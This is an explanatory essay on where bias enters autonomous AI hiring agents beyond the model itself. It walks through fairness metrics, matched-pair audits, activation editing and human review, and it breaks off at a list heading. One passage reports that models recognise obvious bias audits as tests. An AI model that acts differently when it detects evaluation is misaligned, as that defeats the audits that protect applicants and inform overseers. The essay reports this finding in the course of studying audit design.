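# Sources of bias in autonomous AI systems beyond the model

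## What bias means and what surrounds the model

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic and unfair skew in the outcomes people receive from it. The subject drew wide attention in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. By ProPublica's count, the program wrongly labelled black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its maker disputed the analysis and said the tool was fair. COMPAS takes facts about a person and produces a risk score, and a judge decides how to use it.

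An autonomous AI system, or agent, is software that takes a series of actions towards a goal with few or no human approvals along the way. It contains at least one model, whose weights, the numbers fixed by training, determine how it responds to an input. But the agent's effect on people also depends on the data it finds, the software it runs, the instructions its operator wrote and any staff who check its work. Researchers use the term sociotechnical system for the model together with the people, data, software, rules and incentives through which it produces outcomes.

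### Error, disparity and bias

If an employer's software garbles one résumé in fifty, whoever sent it, the error is random. Some good candidates lose out, but over thousands of applications no group loses more than another. If the software garbles mostly résumés that follow another country's layout, the losses fall on the same people every time, and collecting more data only makes the pattern clearer. Calling this skew bias also requires judging it unfair, which no measurement can do.

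A measurement can show a disparity, which is a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups and may or may not be unfair. For example, a hospital hiring surgeons rejects everyone without a medical degree. If two groups have medical degrees at different rates, the hospital's figures will show a disparity. Few people would blame the screening for it, though many might blame something that happened years earlier.

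Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and interviews 40 from A and 28 from B. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, so it is 40% for A and 28% for B. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, here 28/40, or 0.70. A US rule of thumb treats values under 0.8 as a warning sign, but only a warning sign, because one decision can change the ratio a lot when the groups are small. If each group has ten applicants and the employer interviews four from A and three from B, the ratio is 0.75, and interviewing one more applicant from B raises it to 1.

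Unlike either figure, equal opportunity takes account of who could do the job. A process meets this standard when the true positive rate, the share of a group's qualified people who get through, is the same for every group. If 50 of the applicants in A and 35 of those in B are qualified, and every interview went to a qualified person, the true positive rates are 40/50 and 28/35, both 80%. The employer therefore satisfies equal opportunity despite its worrying impact ratio.

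The reverse also happens. If the employer instead interviews 34 people from B, 21 of them qualified, the impact ratio rises to 0.85 and clears the threshold. But a qualified applicant from B now has a 60% chance of an interview, compared with 80% for one from A.

A little algebra shows why the measures come apart. Write *q* for the share of a group that is qualified, *TPR* for the true positive rate and *FPR* for the false positive rate, the share of unqualified people who get through. Then

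selection rate = *TPR* × *q* + *FPR* × (1 − *q*).

If both error rates are the same for A and B, their selection rates differ by (*TPR* − *FPR*) × (*q*A − *q*B). In the first version of the example, that is 0.8 × 0.15, or 12 percentage points, the whole gap between 40% and 28%. The gap closes only if the groups are equally qualified or if the process selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. A claim that a model has passed its fairness tests therefore means little unless we know which tests it passed. Equal opportunity is also hard to check in practice, because an employer seldom learns whether the people it rejected could have done the job.

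### From a score to an agent

These checks are fairly easy to run on a scoring model, because the tester can feed it a file of past applicants and compare the scores across groups. A tester has much more to examine in an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the large AI developer Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside software or sending messages to other agents. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) breaks the design into parts. A perception module takes in data, a reasoning and planning core turns a goal into steps, a memory holds earlier observations and results, and an execution module carries out the steps through tools. The results go back to the planner, which adjusts the next step. A layer above these parts may split a large job among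 several agents, forming a multi-agent system.

An employer might give a hiring agent a vacancy to fill. The agent searches job sites and the company's own files for candidates, reads their records, ranks them, sends rejections to some and books interviews with others. A model does the reading and ranking, perhaps over hundreds of calls, and the output of one call becomes the input of the next.

*Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an invented case in which an agent supporting a personnel department ranks two candidates for a software job. It puts Candidate A first, although Candidate B's experience fits the post better. The ranking reflects the long association of software engineering with men. The paper proposes a remedy outside the model, in which additional "guard" agents inspect the intermediate ranking before the workflow continues. The example provides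 no measurements, but it shows how a problem can arise in a handover between steps, where a test of the final score alone could miss it.

### Where a skew can enter

The model's weights are one source of skew in the hiring agent. The others are easiest to find by following a vacancy through the process.

The agent first searches for candidates. If it looks for electricians on a professional networking site, it will miss those who have no profile there, and they may well be older. No later step can bring them back, and an impact ratio will not show the loss if the employer computes it over the candidates the agent found.

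The agent also needs something to rank candidates by. No records directly measure who is the "best candidate," so the employer picks a proxy target, a measurable quantity that stands in for what it cares about, such as the likelihood of staying two years. A model could predict this perfectly and still rank some people lower because the company's own shift patterns would drive them out.

A single written instruction can also introduce bias. If an employer tells the agent to prefer candidates without gaps in their employment, that puts carers at a disadvantage whichever model the agent uses. Instructions are also a weak way to remove bias. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, adding a fairness instruction to the agents' roles did not reliably reduce bias and in several cases made it worse.

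Tools can introduce bias through ordinary flaws, such as a résumé reader that fails on some layouts or a calendar that offers interviews only during school hours. Memory can carry a recruiter's past rejections into the treatment of new applicants. When one agent summarises candidates for another, any information the summary omits is lost. The arrangement of agents can also matter. In the study of software-writing agents, the bias score for the finished code was 35.95% when a developer agent worked alone, 31.33% when several agents worked in a loose, iterative team and 24.49% when they worked in a fixed sequence of roles. Adding agents reduced bias there because the earlier roles narrowed the task and limited which personal attributes the code could use. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work in which interaction between agents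 produced disparities beyond those of any individual agent, and notes that little is known about whether interaction usually increases or reduces bias.

People act last in the workflow, but they also influence it from the start. A recruiter who sees only the agent's top ten candidates cannot choose the eleventh, and one who overrules the agent mainly when its choice is unfamiliar adds their own skew. The vendor is the organisation that supplies the product, and the deployer is the one that configures it and uses it on people. If the vendor earns a fee for each post filled and the deployer wants to spend fewer hours on screening, neither has much reason to pay for a slower, wider search.

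In their survey, Donta and colleagues conclude that bias in agents "does not stem solely from training data" and can grow as it passes from perception to planning. They present this as an argument about design and do not measure how much each part contributes.

### Levels of review

How much bias matters depends partly on who reviews the agent's decisions and when. With approval before each action, a recruiter confirms every rejection and invitation before it goes out. With sampling afterwards, the recruiter checks only some of the agent's decisions, perhaps one in twenty, after it has acted. With appeal only, nobody reviews a decision unless the candidate complains, and the candidate may not know there is anything to complain about. With no review, the agent's decision stands.

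One agent can work at several levels of autonomy at once. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that developers build around models, describes autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and tool. Many operators also use escalation triggers, which make the agent stop and ask a person when it meets a warning sign such as sensitive data or low confidence. A hiring agent might need approval to book an interview, which takes up a manager's afternoon, but not to send a rejection, which costs the company nothing. Rejections would then get less scrutiny than interview bookings, even though they are more likely to hurt someone.

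*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it impossible for humans to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It recommends that humans make decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and how reversible an action is. Users already behave roughly this way. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that many of them were still watching.

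The level on paper can differ from the level in practice. If a recruiter clicks "approve" four hundred times a day without reading, the agent's work is in effect unreviewed. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) makes this point about approvals in banking and similar businesses. It proposes detecting the problem by checking how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether they catch wrong proposals that a tester has planted.

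### How much agents do unattended

By late 2026 agents do a great deal of work, and people still steer much of it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention (*Research acceleration*, 2026). In OpenAI's second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published in November, the main figure was that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

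Those are AI companies, and ordinary businesses may be well behind them. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Kharazian, 2026) uses records from the payments company Ramp to show that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly AI use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's share of card transactions. Kharazian infers that employees still start and supervise most of the work. The inference is shaky because, as one reader pointed out, an agent that answers customers alone would also be idle on Sundays if the customers write on weekdays. Some firms have also grown more cautious. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes a trade survey in which 56% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents allowed some changes to live software without human review or planned to within a year, down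 from 75% a month earlier.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming and research. Anthropic's study, which covers late 2025 and early 2026, found that software engineering made up almost half of its customers' agent actions and that no other field exceeded a few percentage points. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of actions irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but a hiring agent sends similar emails routinely. Its mistakes are also harder to notice than faulty code, because code often fails visibly, while a good candidate who is rejected usually leaves without objecting.

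### What the two sides dispute

Researchers on both sides of this debate accept that models can be biased. For example, software that Amazon once used to review job applications marked down résumés containing the word "women". Researchers who focus on the model see such cases as the core of the problem, and think the bias should be found and fixed in what the model learned. Others want to evaluate the whole system. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), a study of AI agents that negotiate over how to divide resources, concludes that fairness emerged from the negotiation and that evaluators should test the system instead of the individual agent. That result comes from agents bargaining with each other and may not hold for a hiring process.

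The two sides disagree about how much of the bias in outcomes a model fix would remove. Suppose the hiring agent produces an impact ratio of 0.70 for reasons that nobody would defend, and someone replaces its model with an unbiased one but leaves the candidate sources, target, instructions, tools, reviewers and vendor's contract unchanged. On the model-centred view, the ratio should rise most of the way to 1. On the system-centred view, much of the gap would remain, because the new model would select from the same narrow pool using the same badly chosen target.

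## The case for treating bias as a fault of the model

The model-centred view starts from a comparison between software and the people whose decisions it replaces. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that the hard part of policing discrimination is attribution. Suppose a firm hires fewer women than men, and a court has to find out why. The managers may lie about their reasons, or they may not know them, because people often choose automatically and construct the reasons afterwards. With a program, an investigator can change one feature of an applicant, run the program again and see whether the answer changes.

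Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the paper's four authors, had studied bias in both people and algorithms. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) recalls that for a 2004 study he and a colleague faxed fictitious résumés to employers, set up voicemail numbers and waited months for replies. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. In 2019 he and other colleagues needed only a statistical exercise to find racial bias in a program that allocates extra medical care.

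He found the same contrast in how the biases could be fixed. The résumé study could not identify which firms were at fault, and training people out of implicit bias has modest effects at best. The researchers and the manufacturer both built corrected prototypes of the medical program. A corrected model stays corrected until someone updates it, and the correction reaches every organisation that uses it.

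The third argument compares the software with the human judgment it replaces. Kleinberg and colleagues point to research showing that implicit bias affects decisions most when people decide without a fixed structure. In earlier work on bail decisions in New York, some of the same researchers estimated that an algorithm could in principle reduce the number of people jailed by 42% without increasing crime, and that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most.

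This view doesn't require believing that software is neutral. Kleinberg and colleagues write that "the Achilles' heel of all algorithms is the humans who build them", and they want regulators to examine the builders' choices of data, inputs and target. Mullainathan is optimistic only on the condition of regulation that, he notes, the United States did not have. In its strongest form, the view covers how people built the model as well as its weights. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who held the view "bias-fixers" and described their position as the orthodoxy. Their opponents, the "bias-blockers", wanted to keep AI out of some high-stakes decisions altogether.

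### How a matched-pair audit works

The programs in those arguments mostly turned a table of facts into a prediction. The hiring agent's model is a language model, which reads and writes ordinary text, and nobody can look up which facts it weighs. An auditor can still run it on two nearly identical applications, which is called a matched-pair audit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes one in enough detail to follow.

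The researchers took about 6,000 real US job postings and invented four pairs of candidates for each, making 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and was told to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero so that chance would not decide between the two candidates.

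Most pairs got the same answer twice and therefore reveal nothing about the effect of the name. With GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 1,396 pairs split. The White-named candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 of them, and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The gap in callback rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, the split pairs should fall each way about equally often, like coin tosses. McNemar's test checks this. Writing *b* and *c* for the two counts, it computes

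χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

which here is 509²/1,396, or about 186. Chance alone would push the figure above 3.84 only one time in twenty. Since the four pairs for a posting share the same job, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings 2,000 times, and got a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

Gao and colleagues copied a field experiment that needed about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies to measure a gap of 1.6 points among human recruiters. They repeated their version on 14 models.

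### What the audits have found

In one early résumé audit, the result depended heavily on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models, which convert text into a list of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. They put different names on 554 résumés and looked at the 10% that matched each job most closely. White names did significantly better in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. But the White names were about five and a half times as common in written text, because the researchers had chosen names to reflect the US population. When they used equally common names, Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

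In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured White names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear difference. Two of the nine results disappear after a correction for testing many models. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

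Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found even less demographic bias. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at once. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. To check that their method could detect bias, they planted artificial disparities in the data. The method reliably detected the large disparities but not the smallest, so the result rules out large effects of a name more firmly than small ones. Being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference they measured, and possibly more.

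Names are a thin signal of who someone is, so these results may not mean that developers have largely solved the problem. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying pronouns and descriptive phrases as well as names. A man might be called a "technical lead", for example, and a woman a "people manager". Five models, including the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated salaries in two recruiter roles. The average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role. Much of the gap came from the descriptive phrases. When the researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés with identical phrases for both sexes, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three models in one role and in only one model in the other.

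*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with interview transcripts. Changing the names in Indian transcripts to signal another gender, caste or region had no significant effect on the scores, yet two models scored anonymised Indian transcripts below British ones. An audit that only swapped names would have missed this gap. Some of the gap may reflect better answers from the British speakers, who were older on average than the Indian speakers, all students aged 18 to 23.

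Age may be a bigger problem than race or gender. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, asked ten models to choose between two candidates. The finished models tended to prefer Black, female and younger applicants, and the penalty for older applicants ranged from 1.2% to 12.7% of callbacks. An employer that tested only for race and gender could easily choose a model that penalizes older applicants.

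### Where in training the bias arises

Anyone who wants to fix a model needs to know which stage of training to change. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers shape how it responds to users, partly by fine-tuning it on example instructions and answers.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning on bias. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, and repeated the process with different random seeds. Models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that their biases came more from pretraining than from fine-tuning. The researchers scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, including stereotyping and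 being swayed by an irrelevant number in a question, but did not measure disparities in hiring.

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied social bias more directly in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They examined more than 780 snapshots of models during training and measured how often each assigned a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. In one small model, this tendency rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining and then stayed fairly stable, including during post-training. They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their results show that this would be difficult. Leaving out text from Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both of their tests, but race scores improved on one and worsened on the other.

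Pretraining explains hiring decisions less well. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after post-training. After post-training, the models were on average 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with eight of the ten moving in that direction. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training also produced the reversal on race, though they did not test this. Post-training can change how a model acts on an association from pretraining without removing the association, so a good score on a test of stereotyped sentences is weak evidence about who gets an interview.

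### What happens when someone tries to fix the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried four such instructions, and in simple tests all the models showed almost no bias. Then they added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions in place, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black and female candidates. Reading the model's explanations did not reveal the bias either. For one model, the researchers examined 63 résumés on which changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and the written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

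Removing names is another step, but the rest of a résumé can reveal the same information. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership of a college's alumni network, models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges. Hiding group membership can also do harm. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine teachers who write weaker recommendation letters for Black students. In that case, only a model given the students' race can learn that these students do better at college than their letters suggest, and adjust for it.

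The most promising results come from editing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Karvonen and Marks first averaged the activations for texts about Black and White people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for gender. As the model read a résumé, they moved each activation to a neutral point along that direction:

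*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*)*u*.

Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is the direction scaled to length one, and *m* is the midpoint between the two groups. After the edit, *v*′ · *u* equals *m* for every applicant, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The bias usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5, even when the only clue to an applicant's group was a college. Two of the four edited models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, and the worst affected model lost 3.7 points.

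This is good evidence that a fix inside the model can work where instructions fail. But it covers only two racial groups and two genders, and the researchers could edit only models with public weights. An employer that rents a closed model would have to rely on the vendor or the model's developer to make such a fix.

### Testing the product instead of the model

The main objection to all these audits is that they test a model under conditions its deployment may not share. In the clearest example, Karvonen and Marks found that a paragraph about the employer was enough to produce bias where a test had found none. Models can also recognise a test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been. The models described the obvious matched comparisons as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time, but the disguised ones only 2% of the time.

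An auditor could test the deployed product by sending matched applicants through the whole hiring agent, with the employer's real instructions, tools and shortlist settings, and comparing who gets an interview. Vendors would have to cooperate, and few had when Wilson and Caliskan reviewed the field in 2024. They knew of no external audit of an AI résumé screener for race or gender bias, and only one audit done with a company's cooperation. That audit found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise.

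A product audit meets the objection about conditions, but a gap it finds could come from any part of the product. Like the impact ratio, it leaves out people the agent never found. And if the employer has chosen a poor target, it may harm two applicants with identical records equally, so comparing them shows no difference. Kleinberg and colleagues would examine the target separately, as one of the builders' choices.

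### What the view predicts

If this view is right, making the model fair should by itself close most of the hiring agent's 12-point gap in selection rates. These audits did not follow applicants through a real hiring process, so they do not test this prediction directly.

The prediction still looks doubtful for race. In most of the recent audits, changing a name moved callback rates by three percentage points or less, too little to explain a 12-point gap. The larger effects that Karvonen and Marks found favoured Black and female candidates. If those groups were already behind for other reasons, correcting the model would widen the gap. The prediction looks more plausible for age, where the measured penalties are larger and fall on the applicants who lose out.

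## The case for treating bias as a product of the whole system

The idea that bias comes from more than the program itself is older than language models. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) classified bias in software by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from attitudes and practices that predate the software, as when a bank manager writes racial prejudice into the specifications for a loan program. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology. If a database for matching organ donors with patients shows only a few names per screen, doctors may favour the patients on the first screen over equally suitable ones on later screens.

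Emergent bias appears only once people use the software, often because those people differ from the users its designers had in mind. A cash machine with long written instructions would pass a factory inspection and work well for most customers, but it would fail in a neighbourhood where few people can read.

### Five ways to misjudge fairness

Two decades later, several researchers who had worked on fair machine learning criticised their field on similar grounds. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, so it makes no sense to call software fair on its own. The paper describes five "traps" that follow from trying to do so.

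The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that determines the outcome. A vendor might guarantee that its risk scores keep racial disparity below some level as long as courts use certain thresholds. But judges follow the scores only some of the time, and if a judge overrides them more often for one group, the guarantee may not hold. The portability trap is reusing software in a setting with different needs, which can happen even when the software moves from one court to another.

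The formalism trap is to treat a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. Firing someone because of race is illegal, but the same firing for another reason may be legal. An impact ratio below 0.8 is only the first step in a US discrimination case. The employer can reply that the test is job-related, and the applicant can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

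The ripple effect trap is to ignore how people change their behaviour in response to the software. Judges who see a risk score every day may start to defer to it, or may resist a private company's influence over their work. They may also give more weight to dangerousness than to rehabilitation, because only dangerousness has a score. Finally, the solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must involve technology, without asking whether to build the software at all.

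People who build and test software make these mistakes, so they are most useful as an audit checklist. For example, the name-swapping audits of hiring models measured the model's "yes" or "no" but left out the recruiter who acts on it.

### Locating the fault in the process

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, follow a model from data collection to use. They begin with two hypothetical projects. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. It improves when she adds records of more female patients. A colleague finds that his model for selecting lab technicians rates few women as suitable, but adding more women to the data doesn't help. More data helped the medical model because its training data had included too few women, but the hiring model was trained on skewed human ratings, and the added ratings had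 the same skew.

"A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle" identifies seven sources of harm, including these four. Historical bias arises when accurate data reflect an unfair world. Representation bias arises when the data include too few people from some groups. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and only 1% from China. Measurement bias arises when a proxy works worse for some groups, as when a company monitors one factory more closely than others and therefore records more mistakes there. Aggregation bias arises when a single model serves groups for whom the same information means different things. For example, software may read a line from a Chicago rapper's lyrics as a threat.

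The other three arise later. Learning bias comes from the goals of training. Developers who compress a model to save space can make it worse at handling rare cases. Evaluation bias comes from unrepresentative tests. Dark-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so the benchmarks hid how badly commercial software performed on their faces. Deployment bias arises when people use a model for a purpose it wasn't designed for, such as using a score for the risk of reoffending to set the length of a prison sentence.

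Suresh and Guttag also write the final step as a function:

*d* = *h*(*f*, *x*, *z*).

Here *f* is the model, *x* is a person's record, *z* is information from the surroundings, and *h* is whatever turns all of this into a decision *d*, often a human. Repairing the model changes *f*, so bias that comes from *h* or *z* can remain.

Some repairs to *f* also fail to remove the bias they target. Suresh and Guttag warn that making predictions independent of group membership will probably not fix aggregation bias. The activation editing tested by Karvonen and Marks is a repair of this kind. If a two-year employment gap is weaker evidence of ability for carers than for other applicants, a model that cannot tell who is a carer will keep misinterpreting the gap.

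### The view in official guidance

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted a broad version of this view in voluntary guidance. The guidance, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), divides bias into three categories. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or errors in processing. Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts people use when they design software or interpret its output. Systemic bias comes from institutional procedures and requires no prejudice, since a majority can disadvantage others simply by following existing rules.

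"Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence" says that most attempts to deal with AI bias address only statistical bias. It adds that awareness is unlikely to solve human bias, because people's biases are mostly unconscious. According to NIST's announcement, the main change from the public-comment draft was more emphasis on the setting in which people use AI.

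The guidance describes a problem that group averages can hide. Under US disability law, an employer may be at fault if an applicant does badly on an assessment because of a disability and is rejected as a result. Disabilities differ so much that disabled applicants as a group could score as well as everyone else while the test still excludes some of them. The law may then require the employer to change the process for one person, and adjusting the group's average score would not do that.

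### One fault in the hiring agent

Suppose the hiring agent ranks people with career breaks too low. Before ranking anyone, it looks up recruiters' ratings of past applicants to use as examples, and those recruiters disliked career breaks.

Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this pre-existing bias, and an investigator using their scheme would ask how the recruiters treated career breaks before the company bought the agent. Suresh and Guttag would call it measurement bias, because a rating stands in for ability, and their investigator would compare the ratings with later job performance for people with and without breaks. Schwartz and colleagues would call it human bias, or systemic bias if the recruiters were applying a company rule that rewards unbroken service, so their investigator would read the company's rules. Selbst and colleagues would look at how the vendor tested the product. If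 the test left out the customer's own files, the vendor fell into the framing trap, and someone should repeat the test with those files included.

These checks can give conflicting results. If the ratings predict performance equally well for both groups, the diagnosis of measurement bias is wrong, however much the recruiters disliked career breaks. The checks also lead to different repairs, such as changing the company's rules, finding a better measure of ability or keeping the old ratings away from the agent.

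### Extending the view to agents

All four schemes predate today's agents. Recent work extends the view to them, partly by experiment and partly by argument.

Donta and colleagues base their argument on how agents work. They say that an agent can reinforce skewed data when it reasons from coincidental correlations or incomplete context, and that the way someone specifies its goal affects the people it acts on.

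*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether irrelevant memories about a user can change the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. It compares an agent with no memories, one with neutral memories and one whose memories reflect a particular bias. It counts a change as drift only if the biased memories worsen the settings significantly more than the neutral ones do. This rules out the possibility that any extra text would have the same effect. However, the settings concern performance, safety, security and regulation, and a worse setting does not necessarily hurt one group more than another.

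*Memory Contagion* (2026) examines how the bias of an evaluator, which judges an agent's work, can enter the agent's stored experiences and persist in later tasks. Earlier research had mostly looked for bias within a single task. These experiences are stored outside the model's weights, so replacing the model alone would leave the skewed experiences in place.

The claim that instructions can introduce bias has stronger experimental support. Karvonen and Marks, for example, produced gaps by adding details about an employer. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports a simpler case from 2022, when Google's LaMDA model gave different answers about family depending on whether the question used the word "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson wants evaluators to study an agent's prompts, tools, memory, users and institutions together.

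Someone who holds the model-centred view can reasonably reply that a model so easily swayed by a change of wording is itself faulty. Karvonen and Marks removed most of the gap by editing the model without changing the instructions, so a prompt can trigger a bias that developers can still repair in the model.

That reply works less well for interfaces, because they change how people behave. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. Players faced either a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. Bots were better than people at getting others to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when players were told that their partner was a bot. The experiment supports the general claim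 that outcomes depend on the setting, but it provides little evidence about bias because it did not compare groups of people.

Evidence on multi-agent systems is mixed. In the study of software-writing agents, the arrangement of agents mattered. But *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025), a paper on stereotypes in multi-agent systems, cites earlier studies in which agents often reflected the biases of their underlying models.

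### The institutional version

A stronger version of the view holds that an organisation's power and purpose are the decisive causes of bias, and that technical fixes can make a bad system look respectable. Bano and Zowghi (2026) come close to this when they write that technical fixes often treat bias as a property of the model "when much of it originates from outside the system". They want investigators to ask who made the decisions behind a product and who was left out of them.

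Bano and Zowghi's own evidence does not show that causes outside the model matter more than those inside it. In 2025 they gave GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles, and both favoured men, especially for senior roles. The exercise tested only two models and varied nothing around them, and most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured women. Bano and Zowghi also reviewed reported AI incidents, which include only harms that someone noticed, and found that almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue. They traced the harms partly to training data and partly to neglect during design and deployment.

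Selbst and colleagues explain how an institution might adopt a technical improvement without becoming fairer. They cite research on two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already in a power struggle, and control of the new machines became part of it. A hiring agent could likewise give more power to the managers who already decide what counts as a good candidate.

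They also warn of "rhetorical closure", in which influential people declare a problem solved and move on. If an employer defines fairness as an impact ratio above 0.8 and meets that target, rejected applicants may find it harder to get complaints heard about other problems, such as an unnecessary job requirement.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar argument to public services. A model that decides who gets scarce help can make the policies that keep it scarce seem legitimate, when providing more of it might do more good than ranking people better.

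However, abandoning a model leaves the institution in place. Liu and colleagues stress that officials without one would fall back on their own discretion or on fixed priority categories. In research they cite on housing vouchers, those categories mixed health needs with local ties and traditional ideas about who deserves help. Outcomes can also improve after an institution adopts software. In 2017 New Jersey moved to replace judges' discretion over pretrial release with an algorithmic risk assessment, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%. Wider reforms at the time make it hard to tell how much of the drop was due to the tool.

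The institutional version is most convincing where the purpose itself is unfair, because a more accurate model would serve that purpose better. The broader claim that technical repairs delay reform rests mainly on argument and historical parallels. Testing it would require comparing organisations that repaired their software with similar ones that did not, and seeing which later changed their policies.

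### Can the view be tested?

A view that treats everything as a cause may end up explaining any result. Its supporters can credit the setting when a repair works and blame it when the repair fails. An investigator with a month and a small budget also cannot examine a whole society. Schwartz and colleagues partly concede the point, describing sociotechnical approaches as an emerging area that still needs ways to measure the factors it covers.

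Selbst and colleagues answer the practical worry by recommending a modest boundary that includes at least one technical element and one social one. They also recommend that investigators say which parts of the system any guarantee of fairness covers. For the hiring agent, that could mean testing the ranking model together with the recruiters who approve its choices. Such a study is manageable, though it will miss causes outside the boundary.

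Liu and colleagues want researchers to measure how a model changes decisions and outcomes, and they cite studies that have done so. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. In another trial, researchers randomly gave some caseworkers software that recommended programmes for jobseekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so a better model would have made little difference. Such studies can also show that the model is at fault. A widely used program for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening condition, missed 67% of the patients who had it, despite raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. None of these results measures bias between groups, but researchers could use the same methods to measure it.

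The system-centred view makes several predictions that could turn out to be false:

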